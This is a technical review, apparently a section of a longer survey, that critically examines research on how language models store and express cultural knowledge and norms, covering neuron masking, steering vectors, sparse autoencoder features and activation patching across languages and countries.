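The Persian and Igbo results could mean that a model has little local knowledge in those languages, or that it has such knowledge but reads the language badly. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two in 13 languages and about 80 models. They asked general questions and questions about local culture, each in English and in the local language. The difference between local-language and English performance on general questions measures proficiency, and subtracting it from the difference on cultural questions leaves what the team calls the knowledge gap:

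knowledge gap = (local − English on cultural questions) − (local − English on general questions)

The team measured performance in log-odds, using a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. For a question that a language model answers correctly half the time in English, a difference of −1.22 lowers the chance of a correct answer to 23 per cent, and a difference of −0.27 lowers it to 43 per cent.

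| Languages, from least to most resources | General questions | Cultural questions | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

Every model shown did better on general questions in English than in any of the local languages shown. On cultural questions, the local languages' disadvantage was much smaller, and the best-resourced group did better than English. The knowledge gap was positive in 98 per cent of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that local languages usually give models better access to local knowledge, but that the models' weak proficiency in those languages hides this in the raw scores.

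However, the two kinds of questions came from opposite directions. The general questions were originally in English and the local versions are translations, while the cultural questions came mostly from local exams and the English versions are translations. Suppose that a translated question costs a model t in log-odds, because the wording is less natural or because the model saw the original during training. Let p be the effect of proficiency and k the real knowledge advantage:

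general questions: p − t

cultural questions: p + k + t

knowledge gap: k + 2t

The translation effect, t, counts twice in the gap, so if t were about 0.38, enough to lower a 50 per cent chance to 41 per cent, it would produce a gap of 0.76 even with no knowledge advantage. Native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, which should reduce t, but a model may still have seen the originals. The real advantage is probably smaller than the published figures. A set of local general questions, written in each language and translated into English, would help measure t.

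Another comparison uses questions about mythology rather than questions from local exams. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* asked 18 models to name figures such as the sun god in ten traditions, with five wordings in English and five in a modern language associated with the tradition. On average, the models scored 4 points higher in English. They scored 24 points higher in English for Greek mythology and 18 points higher for Egyptian, but 7 points lower for Chinese and 6 points lower for Finnish. The last two differences are small, given that scores for two sets of English wordings about Mesopotamian mythology differed by almost 4 points. The paper suggests that the better language for a question depends on the language in which people have documented the tradition. Modern Egyptians speak Arabic, but most of a model's training text about Ra may be in English.

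Whether a model got a name right was also much more consistent between wordings in the same language (average correlation 0.57) than between wordings in different languages (0.29). Counting a name as known if the model produced it in either language gave 36 per cent more known names than the better single language. This is decent evidence that some knowledge is easier to reach in one language than in another. The paper makes the stronger claim that different languages draw on different parts of the same internal representation. But it recorded internal states only for English text, so it could not check whether the representation is the same in both languages.

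### Are more specialised neurons active?

Ying and colleagues looked for neurons that might explain why models do better in the matching language. While a model wrote its answer to a question, they selected the neurons with the five highest activations in each layer, and called these its key neurons. They then compared the English and, say, Chinese versions of the question:

specialised share = (key neurons in Chinese but not in English) / (all key neurons in Chinese)

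Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, so a question has at most 160 key neurons. If 91 of them were not key neurons for the English version, the specialised share would be 57 per cent.

That was the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct across six languages when the question matched the culture. The average was 66 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 67 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Chinese, Indonesian, Persian and Korean, Llama-3's share was higher for questions about the matching culture than for questions about the United States. It was lower in Sundanese, where the model also had no advantage in the matching language. Qwen followed the same pattern, with a higher share in Chinese and Korean and a lower one in Persian and Sundanese. Spanish did not fit the pattern, which the team attributes to its similarity to English.

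The correspondence between neurons and scores might come from the answers themselves. A Chinese answer about American sport may contain "NBA" in Latin letters, as in English, while an answer about a Chinese festival is more likely to be in Chinese characters. The neurons involved in producing the answers would then differ more between the two languages for the festival question. A model that does better in Chinese must also answer some questions differently in the two languages. One could control for both effects by comparing only questions for which the model gives the same correct answer, in the same script, in both languages.

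The specialised share also does not distinguish language units from joint units, because both are active for a Chinese question about China and inactive for its English translation. To find the joint units, the team could have looked for neurons that are key for Chinese questions about China but not for the equivalent Chinese questions about the United States. The team masked key neurons only to choose the number five, checking that masking hurt answers about American culture and left science test results mostly unchanged. No one masked the specialised Chinese neurons to see whether the advantage of asking in Chinese disappeared.

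### Interventions

In Qian and Scherrer's reading test, copying a middle-layer state from a run in one language into a run in another largely determined the second run's answer. This is hard to explain if the two languages use entirely separate paths. But the answers were the letters A to D, which are the same in every language, and the copied state might contain little more than the chosen letter. Each question also came with a passage containing the answer, so the model did not need to recall anything about a culture.

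Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, added a language's vector to one layer while the model answered cultural questions. They found modest gains that depended heavily on the layer and the language, with losses in some cases.

Masking experiments in a model that processes both images and text come closer to testing culture neurons. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) identified neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B for six groups in India that speak different languages. Masking a group's neurons changed accuracy on that group's questions by between −3 and +4 points. Masking the Urdu neurons raised accuracy in Tamil by 3.7 points, so these neurons don't behave like knowledge about India shared by all six languages. But Bengali and Tamil speakers differ in customs as well as language, so culture still varies between groups within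 the same country.

A more direct test would mask CULNIG's neurons for South Korea and then ask all four versions of each question. If these are culture neurons, masking them should make answers about South Korea worse in both Korean and English, but have little effect on answers about the United States. Patching could test the same distinction without selecting neurons, by copying a middle-layer state from an English question about South Korea into the Korean version about the United States. If that state represents the country independently of language, the model should name a South Korean snack in Korean.

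## Culture as directions and learned features, and how it reaches the output

A single neuron may be the wrong unit for studying culture. It may respond to several unrelated things. It may also carry only a small part of a concept, because hundreds of neurons can each contribute a little to the same change in a token's vector. Some researchers therefore study that change directly, as a direction in the residual stream, without identifying the neurons that produce it.

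### Steering vectors

To find the direction for a country, researchers can run the same questions through a model with and without a statement such as "I live in Turkey". They take the last token's vector at one layer in every run, average each group and subtract:

v = mean(with the statement) − mean(without it)

The result is a steering vector. Suppose that a token's vector had three entries instead of several thousand, and that two questions gave (3, 0, 5) and (5, 2, 3) with the statement and (2, 2, 5) and (2, 4, 3) without it. The means are (4, 1, 4) and (2, 3, 4), so v is (2, −2, 0). To steer the model on a new question, researchers add a multiple of v at that layer while the model runs:

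r′ = r + αv

With α = 1, a vector of (1, 5, 2) becomes (3, 3, 2). A negative α pushes the model away from Turkey.

Now suppose that formal wording changes the vector by (2, 2, 0). The first entry rises by 2 for both Turkey and formal wording, so that entry alone can't distinguish them. The two directions are still easy to tell apart because they are perpendicular (2 × 2 + (−2) × 2 + 0 × 0 = 0). Adding one leaves the vector's position along the other unchanged.

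The subtraction keeps everything that differs consistently between the two groups. Here that includes what the model associates with Turkey, but also the fact that the user mentioned a country at all.

### The stated-country gap

Models often give American answers to people who write in languages other than English. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o, when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, answered orange. When the question mentioned Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there. The model had the information but did not use it when only the language implied Japan.

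The team measured this with about 12,000 two-option questions concerning the United States, Turkey, Russia, France and Bangladesh. One asks for the most common alcoholic drink "around here", with rakı and whiskey as the options. The stated-country gap compares two versions of each question:

gap = P(local answer | in English, country stated) − P(local answer | in the local language, no country stated)

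The gap was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B, and 37 for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B. The largest gap was 68 points, for Bengali in Aya-8b, a multilingual model.

This formula changes the language and the context together, so part of the Bengali gap may reflect poor Bengali. But language isn't the whole explanation, because stating the country also helped with American answers, where both versions are in English. Even a single word from the culture, such as a local dish or currency, narrowed the gap sharply in every model and language when placed before the question.

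A gap isn't always a fault, because some questions ask which city the user probably lives in, and a person who writes in Turkish may live in Berlin. GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of the city questions when no country was stated, which seems reasonable.

Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching on Gemma2-9b-it, which has 42 layers, to find where the local answer emerges. An English prompt offered (1) George and (2) Sergey as common names "here", and the model chose George. The Russian translation labelled the options A and B. The team copied the last token's vector from the Russian run into the English one, one layer at a time. Copying at an early layer changed little, and copying at a late layer made the model answer with the Russian prompt's letter. Copying at layers in between made the model more likely to answer "2", for Sergey. This effect rose at layer 23 and fell at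 layer 30. It appeared at the same layers, and was stronger, when both prompts were in the local language and only one stated the country.

So at those depths the copied vector favours Sergey without yet specifying the label "B". Because both prompts ask the same question, the vector might represent Russia in general or only the choice of Sergey. Steering is a better test of whether a direction is general, because the same vector has to work on many questions.

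Steering worked from about layer 19 to layer 28. A vector computed from English prompts also made answers more local in the other languages, and subtracting it made them more American. The table shows the percentage of local answers, which would be 50% with guessing. The first steering vector was computed from all four kinds of question, and the second only from questions about names.

| Questions | No country stated | Steered (all questions) | Steered (names only) | Country stated |
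|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| Names | 60.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 90.9 |
| Customs, written by a model | 55.7 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 78.6 |
| CulturalBench | 75.2 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 86.0 |

Veselovsky and colleagues conclude that the vector works across tasks, since the one derived from names also helps with cities and customs. But while steering with the vector derived from all questions achieves nearly two-thirds of the improvement that comes from stating the country on questions about cities, it achieves only about a sixth on CulturalBench, a gain of less than two points. The questions about names and cities mostly test where the model assumes the user lives, whereas CulturalBench tests knowledge of customs. The vector therefore seems to change the assumed country more reliably than it brings out facts about that country.

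The team also looked for a universal vector that would make the model answer for whichever country the prompt's language suggests. They averaged the vectors for four countries and tested the result on the fifth. For Russia, the universal vector raised the share of local answers from 55.1 to 69.1 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent using Russia's own vector and 85.8 per cent when the country was stated. For France, it added only 4 points.

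Two results suggest that the universal vector does more than steer the model away from American answers, a possible explanation because one option was always American. The vector also helped when every option came from a different country. And when the team averaged the four other countries' vectors and applied the result to English prompts, the share of American answers rose from 59.9 to 66.4 per cent. A vector that only pushed away from the United States should have lowered that share. The team acknowledges that this evidence is preliminary because it covers only five countries.

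Steering may have an advantage over stating the country in free writing. Stating the country made the stories that Gemma2-9b-it wrote for one prompt more alike, raising their average similarity across the five languages from 0.33 to 0.37, compared with 0.34 under steering. GPT-4o, as judge, also rated the steered stories less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture than those with a stated country. The lower similarity may partly reflect a weaker effect from steering, because a story with less Turkish content has less room for Turkish clichés.

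### One direction for shared knowledge, another for local answers

Developers often want a model to answer equally well in every language, so they train it to represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways. This is called cross-lingual alignment. It helps with questions such as how much of the human body is water, but it could worsen the answer to "What is the emergency number?", which should depend on where the user is.

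*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested four alignment methods on Gemma 3 12B in six languages. It measured shared knowledge with translated academic questions and local knowledge with BLEnD questions that had the country removed. All four methods raised the average score on the academic questions, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but lowered the score on BLEnD. One method gained 1.9 points on the academic questions and lost 3.4 on BLEnD.

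One of the methods pushes the model towards its English state with a steering vector, which is the average activation for questions in English minus the average for the same questions in another language. Han and colleagues compared this English vector with a localising vector, made from questions with and without a stated country, as in the Turkish example. They applied each to a model they had trained on translated instructions. At a middle layer, the localising vector raised the BLEnD score from 46.9 to 48.1 per cent, and the English vector lowered it to 46.5.

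The English vector helped most at layer 20 and the localising vector at layer 28, where the two were also closest to perpendicular. In shallower layers they pointed in similar directions, so adding one also added some of the other. Adding both in the same run, each at its best layer, gave better results on the academic questions than the English vector alone and also improved local answers.

This is good evidence that one can adjust the use of shared knowledge and the preference for local answers separately, at least in this model, but weaker evidence about where cultural facts are. Nearly any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular, so the similarity in shallower layers needs more explanation than the lack of it at layer 28. Later layers can also mix two directions that start out perpendicular. The localising vector is again the difference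 that stating a country makes, so it may indicate which country to answer for without containing any facts about it.

Layer 28 is in the middle third of the 48-layer model, 58 per cent of the way through, so it is less deep than the paper's word "deeper" suggests.

Alignment made the models more likely to choose the American or British option on BLEnD questions that had one. Steering lowered that rate by up to 4 points, but never to the original model's level. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment permanently destroys some cultural nuance. That is possible, but steering with one vector at one layer is a weak test of whether that information is gone. If the aligned models answered the original BLEnD questions, which name the country, as well as they did before alignment, then alignment would have changed only which country they assume by default.

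### Features for countries

A sparse autoencoder offers a unit between the single neuron and the single vector for a whole country. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, gathered 4,334 statements about 22 countries, half of them written by GPT-4.1, and recorded each feature's highest activation on each statement. They then ranked the features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation a reduces uncertainty about the country c:

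I = Σ P(a, c) log [ P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c)) ]

This ranking favours features that several countries share. Suppose all 22 countries are equally common and a feature is either on or off. If it is on only for Greece, its mutual information is 0.18 nats. If it is on for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, it is 0.47 nats, because the feature divides the countries more evenly. CAPE, by contrast, favours neurons that fire on only one culture's text.

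The team did find a feature shared by those four countries, at layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, and a machine-written description links it to olives and olive oil. Another feature, at layer 33, responds to tea and is active for 18 of the 22 countries. These features probably represent topics. The olive oil feature would presumably also respond to a text about Californian olive groves. It helps identify a country only because people write about olives more often in connection with some places than others.

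Features in layers 0 to 15 mostly respond to words such as "Indian", while those in layers 33 to 41 respond to cuisine, institutions and politics. A linear classifier could also identify the country from the residual stream at every layer, even after the team removed country names from the statements. It did better in later layers, and its best score was 53 out of 100, where chance is 4.5. The model may not use the information at those layers, though. The team also varied only the country, so the features don't show whether the model represents a country the same way in Persian and English.

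To steer towards a country, Khanuja and colleagues averaged the selected features over that country's statements, subtracted the average for the other countries, and converted the result into a residual stream vector. Two language models then judged stories from the steered model against stories from a model prompted with "I am from [country]". In the best setting for Gemma-2-9B, the judges rated the steered story more faithful to the culture in 48 per cent of comparisons and the prompted story in 24 per cent. For rare cultural content, they preferred the steered story by 53 to 17 per cent. The team interprets this as evidence that models contain more knowledge about many countries than prompting elicits.

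The team's method for choosing the steering strength probably inflates these figures. For each country, they chose the weakest strength that kept the text fluent and scored higher for cultural content than naming the country did. If they tested strengths on the same prompts as the final comparison, steering had an advantage from the start. The judges also rated how cultural a story seemed, not whether its facts were correct. Steering also did badly for some countries: when the prompt named no country, steering towards Egypt won 5 comparisons and lost 11. When the prompt named Egypt, it won 13 and lost 5. So the vector helped the model write about Egypt but was not enough on its own to direct it there.

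### Practical control on a shared test

Steering looks less effective in the system that Al Ghussin and colleagues entered in SemEval-2026, a competition between language-processing systems. The system answered BLEnD-style questions with fixed answers, so no judge had to decide what seemed cultural. With steering, the main model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 87 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, which put the team seventh of 17. In later tests across several models, the average gain from steering was below half a point in each configuration, though single combinations of language and region gained up to 1.5 points.

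The team also added random vectors of the same kind at the same layers. Their effects were close to zero, while the effects of the language vectors varied more and included some large losses. This suggests that the effects were specific to the language vectors, but steering with them did not reliably help. The team had picked layer 26 during development, but the best layers in the later tests were 2 and 3 for multiple-choice questions and 7 and 8 for short answers.

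This tests cultural steering only indirectly. The vectors came from ordinary sentences translated into many languages, so they represent languages, and Spain and Mexico shared one. Veselovsky and colleagues had found that a vector from translated questions minus their English versions localises less well than one from prompts that state the country. The competition prompt also named the region, so a vector that mainly changes the assumed country would add little.

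### Names that models recognise but do not produce

According to *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, local knowledge that models contain but that doesn't appear in their answers is lost in the output matrix, which turns the last layer's vector into token probabilities. The paper's questions cover 27 roles, such as the thunder god, in ten mythologies.

The first measurement tests whether a model's internal state distinguishes the mythologies. Each input is a sentence of the form "Ukko embodies the role of the thunder god", which doesn't mention Finland. The researchers average the residual stream over the tokens of the name and train a linear classifier to predict which of the ten mythologies the name comes from. The second measurement is a multiple-choice question whose options are the ten mythologies' names for the same role. In the third, the model must produce the name,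 given the mythology and the role.

| Task | Average accuracy over 18 models |
|---|---|
| Classifier identifies the mythology from the internal state | 79% |
| Model picks the right name from ten | 67% |
| Model produces the name in English | 26% |

The chance level for the first two tasks is 10 per cent, but a classifier that uses only the spelling of a name gets 60 per cent. In every model, the most common outcome was that the classifier identified the mythology but the model gave a wrong name. This happened for 51 to 76 per cent of the names, 65 per cent on average. Both failed for another 18 per cent on average. That would leave only 17 per cent of names correct, which doesn't match the 26 per cent in the table, so the paper may have counted correct answers differently in the two analyses.

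The paper concludes that the models represent the culture but lose it when they produce an answer. However, the classifier's task is much easier than the model's. The classifier only has to link the name in the sentence about Ukko to Finland, while the model has to produce the name from Finland and thunder. Many people who would recognise Ukko as Finnish couldn't name the Finnish thunder god. The multiple-choice task also shows the names, so the fall from 67 to 26 per cent may reflect the ordinary difference between recognising a name and recalling it.

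The wrong answers also look more like failed recall than like a suppressed right answer. When a model got a name wrong in all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1 per cent of the time. If the output matrix were replacing "Ukko" with a dominant name such as "Zeus", we would expect the same wrong answer more often. The multiple-choice task does show some sign of such replacement, since 49 per cent of the errors about Roman figures were the Greek counterpart, against 11 per cent expected by chance.

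The output matrix also cannot explain why models produce some names in one language and not in another, because the matrix is the same for every prompt. If a model names a god when asked in Finnish but not in English, the vectors that reach the matrix must already differ, so the cause lies in the layers before it. The paper's patching results also point to the late layers.

### Whether further training could repair the loss

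*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* has a practical implication for national models. It argues that continued pretraining improves the internal representation, which can help with names that a model fails to represent but "cannot directly affect" the larger group of names that the model represents but fails to produce. The paper recommends changing the output side instead, for example by retrieving documents or training on cultural questions and answers.

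This doesn't follow, even if the loss is in the output matrix, because full continued pretraining normally updates that matrix along with the layers. The score of token k before the model converts scores to probabilities is w(k) · h, where h is the last layer's vector and w(k) is the token's row in the output matrix. Suppose the training text says that the Finnish thunder god is Ukko, and the model gives the right next token a probability p. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes that token's row by

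Δw = η (1 − p) h

and so raises its score for the same h by η (1 − p) |h|². The change is largest when p is small, which is the case for a name that the model represents but doesn't produce. Training on the sentence therefore acts most strongly on the very failures that the paper says it can't reach.

The argument is closer to being right if developers keep the output matrix fixed or train only small added modules inside the layers. But such training still changes h, and therefore the score of every token. Experiments are needed to find out whether a national corpus mentions Ukko often enough, and whether the model can then answer a differently worded question.

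### Recall first, selection later

One hypothesis could reconcile most of the findings about depth. When a user asks in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, MLPs in the earlier layers retrieve stored facts about pumpkins, including that they are orange in the United States and green in Japan. Layers around or past the middle then give more weight to one of these colours, depending on the country that the prompt states or suggests. The upper layers turn that colour into a Japanese word.

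Five of the results come from versions of the same model, Gemma 3 12B, so their layer numbers are comparable:

| Layers (of 48) | Finding |
|---|---|
| 7 and 9–14 | Contain nearly half of CULNIG's culture-general neurons |
| 18–22 | Knowing the country begins to improve predictions of which false statements the model resists |
| 20 | The English vector helps most with shared knowledge |
| 28 | The localising vector helps most with local answers |
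| Mostly upper layers | Contain the neurons that CAPE selects |

This order fits the results. Masking the CULNIG neurons removes correct answers even when the question names the country, as expected if these neurons recall facts. A vector added at layer 28 can't affect what layers 7 to 14 do with the same token, so if it produces a better local answer, the model must either have recalled that answer already or recall it later. The small gains on CulturalBench also fit, since changing the assumed country late can only bring out facts that the model retrieves. CAPE's neurons fit if they mainly help with wording, which would explain why masking them had no significant effect on English multiple-choice questions.

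No one has tested the two halves of this hypothesis together. One could do so in Gemma 3 12B by masking CULNIG's neurons for South Korea, adding the localising vector at layer 28, and asking Korean questions that don't name the country. If the hypothesis is right, the model should give fewer American answers but still get many Korean ones wrong. If the vector restored the right answers, the masked neurons would not be the main place where the model recalls them.

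Other results fit the hypothesis less well. The best steering layers in Qwen2.5-72B were near the input, though the gains there were tiny and came from language vectors. The features for cuisine and institutions in the last layers of Gemma-2-9B could represent recalled facts on their way to the output, or they could equally show that the model adds cultural content late. The mythology questions name the tradition, so the model has little to select, yet it usually fails. If the hypothesis is right, most of those failures happen during recall, well before the output matrix.

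The order of the steps can't be the same for every question. An early MLP can recall what Iranians eat for breakfast only if its input already carries the information that the question is about Iran, so when the prompt names the country, part of the selection has to come first. The difference in depth might also come from which tokens each method covers, since CULNIG can pick any token in the question, while the patching experiments change only the last one. Cultural effects would then appear deeper in the patching experiments even if the model had no separate stage for choosing a local answer.

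## Whether norms and values use the same neurons as cultural facts

Most evidence so far comes from questions about facts, such as what people eat or what colour a pumpkin is. Norms and values may work differently, because a model can encode a norm without giving answers that follow it.

In Indonesia, for example, a host usually doesn't open a guest's present straight away. A model knows this norm if it can say, when asked, whether opening it immediately would be acceptable there. Predicting survey answers means estimating how most Indonesians would rate that behaviour. The model acts on the norm if its advice follows it, even when the user doesn't mention the custom. If the user doesn't mention a country either, the advice shows which norm the model follows by default.

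*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B both know a taboo but violate it when an English question only implies it. A high score on a test of knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on a test of behavior. Two recent projects test action more directly than older benchmarks do. In their benchmark *CultureLens*, Arif and colleagues ask what someone should do in an everyday situation. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) make models choose between two actions in a dilemma.

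| Test | What the model does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | Picks a country's usual snack, sport or holiday custom | Knowing a fact |
| NormAd | Judges whether behaviour in a story is acceptable in a named country | Knowing a norm |
| WorldValuesBench | Answers a survey question as a person from a named country | Predicting survey answers |
| CultureLens, two options | Picks what a person should do | Mostly knowing a norm |
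| CultureLens, written advice | Writes what a person should do | Acting on a norm |
| Dilemmas | Chooses between two actions | Acting on a value |

Yamamoto and colleagues score survey predictions by how close they are to the country's majority answer:

score = 1 − |majority answer − model's answer| / largest possible distance

If most people in a country answer 1 on a scale from 1 to 4, a model that answers 2 gets two-thirds of the credit. A model can do fairly well with moderate answers that hardly vary between countries. This is a concern because *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) found that four leading models severely underestimated how much 90 societies differ in their ratings of 150 everyday scenarios. The models did better on kissing and flirting, and somewhat better when prompted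 in the local survey language.

### Neurons found with norms instead of facts

CULNIG, which ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the right answer, originally used only BLEnD's factual questions. To compare facts with norms, Yamamoto and colleagues ran it again on gemma-3-12b-it with half of the NormAd stories and kept the other half for testing. CULNIG selected 8,087 neurons with BLEnD and 7,989 with NormAd. The two sets share 1,347 neurons, about 17 per cent of each.

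Two random sets of this size would share only about 70 neurons, so the overlap is far above chance. The 17 per cent overlap may not be low, though, because even two sets found with different factual questions might overlap only partly. Running CULNIG separately on two halves of BLEnD would show how much overlap to expect when the kind of question stays the same.

The table gives the model's scores after masking different parts of the two sets. "Fact-only" neurons are in the BLEnD set but not the NormAd set, and "norm-only" neurons are the reverse.

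| Neurons masked | Number | BLEnD | NormAd | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.2 | 55.4 | 64.1 | 79.7 |
| Fact-only | 6,740 | 51.4 | 51.1 | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| Norm-only | 6,642 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Shared | 1,347 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 62.6 | 79.1 |
| All of these | 14,729 | 34.7 | 47.1 | 54.5 | 73.8 |

Masking the norm-only neurons lowered the model's score by about 5 points on norms and 2 on facts. Masking the fact-only neurons lowered it by about 4 points on norms and 13 on facts. Guessing scores 33 on NormAd, which tests norms, and 25 on BLEnD, which tests facts. Masking the norm-only neurons removed 22 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing on norms and 5 per cent on facts. Masking the fact-only neurons removed 20 per cent on norms and 33 per cent on facts.

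The separation is partial and asymmetric. The model keeps nearly all its factual ability when it loses the norm-only neurons, but losing the fact-only neurons hurts its judgement of norms almost as much as losing the norm-only ones. On NormAd, those two losses differ by about seven stories out of 1,300.

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the same neurons can encode both cultural knowledge and values. That may be right, since judging a story about a dinner in Egypt probably requires knowing some facts about Egypt. But some of the fact-only neurons may have ranked just below the cut-off on NormAd, which would make them norm neurons too. Others may support more general abilities, since masking the fact-only neurons lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, the test of general knowledge, by 3.6 points, nearly as much as it lowered the score on NormAd.

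The two runs also used different controls. The BLEnD control contained no question, whereas the NormAd control kept the whole story and left only the country blank, so it also removed neurons that help the model understand the story. Some of the difference between the sets may therefore come from the controls rather than from any difference between facts and norms.

Even the shared neurons seem to matter mainly for facts. Masking them lowered the model's score by 9 points on BLEnD but only 1.3 points on NormAd. Masking 8,087 random neurons lowered its score on the full NormAd benchmark by almost as much, 1 point.

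Values measured by surveys show no such separation. Masking the fact-only, norm-only and shared neurons separately lowered the WorldValuesBench score by 1.1 to 1.8 points per group, or 4.3 in total, but masking all three groups together lowered it by 9.6. Perhaps the model can predict survey answers in several ways, so that one group of neurons compensates for another. Or losing 14,729 neurons may damage the model more generally, as the 5.9-point fall on CommonsenseQA suggests. Masking the same number of random neurons would help distinguish these explanations. The effect on values also varies between models. Masking the BLEnD neurons in phi-4 and Falcon3 slightly raised their survey scores.

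The single-country neuron sets suggest that norms and values use partly different neurons from cultural facts. Masking these sets produces a clear country pattern on BLEnD but not on NormAd, and Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the neurons capture less about etiquette and values. However, they identified the neurons using BLEnD, and NormAd has only about 35 stories per country. A single story therefore changes a country's score by almost 3 points, and this noise could easily hide a real pattern.

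### Recognising a norm and producing it

CultureLens contains 9,261 scenarios about 75 countries. Like NormAd, it takes its norms from the *Cultural Atlas*, and a language model wrote the scenarios. In one Indonesian scenario, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party, and the question is what the host should do with it. Arif and colleagues gave the scenarios to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B, with or without a country and a statement of the norm. The models either chose between two options or wrote advice. Two other language models compared the advice with the documented norm, and human annotators agreed with each of these judging models about 86 per cent of the time.

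The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the documented norm.

| Information in the prompt | Format | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | Two options | 69.9 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| No country | Written | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | Two options | 75.6 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Country | Written | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Country and true norm | Written | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
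| Country and false norm | Written | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

Even when the country was named, the models chose the documented behaviour in a two-option test more often than they recommended it in written advice. When Gemma chose the right option, its advice matched the norm only 69 per cent of the time. Multiple-choice tests therefore overstate how well a model will follow norms in practice. The two-option test is also a weak measure of cultural knowledge, because the models got 70 to 78 per cent right when the country was not given, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

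Part of the gap comes from how the judges scored written answers. One question was how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend. Gemma's answer listed thermal baths, museums and walks, and the judges marked it as only partly aligned because the documented norm is to spend free time with family. In a sample of 60 of these partly aligned answers, 36 were accurate about the country but left out the documented behaviour, which is a less serious failure than advising someone to break a norm.

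### The default is closest to the United States

When the prompt named no country, the models' written advice matched the norms of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Arif and colleagues also read 45 answers that conflicted with the norms of other countries. All but one recommended something specific, typically the direct, punctual and egalitarian manners of an office, such as the man extending his hand first or a colleague going by first name.

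To look for this default inside the models, the team compared the vector at the last token of the prompt with and without a country:

shift = |vector with country − vector without| / |vector without|

A small shift means that the model's internal state was already close to the one for that country. The measurements come from layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 26 of 48 in Gemma and 36 of 64 in Qwen. In all three models, the United States had the smallest average shift of the 75 countries, at 52 to 73 per cent of the average for non-Anglophone countries. The shifts for Canada and Britain were always among the four smallest, but in Gemma, Australia's ranked tenth and New Zealand's 31st. "Anglophone default" therefore describes the models' advice better than their internal states, which are closest to the one for the United States but not identical to it.

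Naming the country helped more for countries with larger shifts, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. This links the internal default to behaviour but doesn't show that one causes the other. All the prompts were in English, so a model might have a different default when someone writes in Persian.

The models' internal states also contain some information related to values. Among the 43 countries that the World Values Survey covers, pairs of countries with similar survey answers tended to have similar internal-state vectors. The correlations were 0.28 to 0.52, or 0.23 to 0.44 after adjusting for geography. However, the models may not use this information when they give advice.

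### Reading a norm from the prompt

Stating a false norm together with the country made the advice worse than giving no information. When told that people in Indonesia open presents immediately, the models usually recommended doing so. Their answers also depended heavily on how the prompt presented the claim. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, only 5 to 7.5 per cent of answers followed the documented norm. When the user expressed doubt about the claim, that share was 43 per cent for Llama, 60 per cent for Gemma and 91 per cent for Qwen.

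To find where the false norm takes effect, Arif and colleagues blocked attention from the answer to the norm's tokens in chosen layers. The norm stayed in the prompt, but those layers could not pass information directly from it to the answer.

| Access to the false norm | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 18.0 | 14.2 |
| Blocked in layers 12–15 (Llama) or 18–23 (Gemma) | 47.0 | 59.0 |
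| Blocked in all layers | 58.0 | 66.5 |
| Norm not in the prompt | 58.8 | 68.0 |

The figures are percentages of advice that matched the documented norm. Blocking four layers in Llama had 73 per cent of the effect of blocking all 32, and blocking six in Gemma had 86 per cent. Blocking the same number of layers nearer the output raised the share of matching advice by only about 2 points. In Llama, eight attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention module) accounted for almost all of the four layers' effect. In Gemma, the eight strongest heads accounted for about a fifth.

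The team couldn't block attention in the same way in most of Qwen's layers, so it replaced the vectors at the norm's tokens with the average vector of the text describing the situation. Doing this after layer 24 of 64 raised the share of matching answers from 47.0 to 76.5 per cent, but doing it after layer 36 raised it to only 54.5 per cent, so the norm had already had most of its effect on the answer by then.

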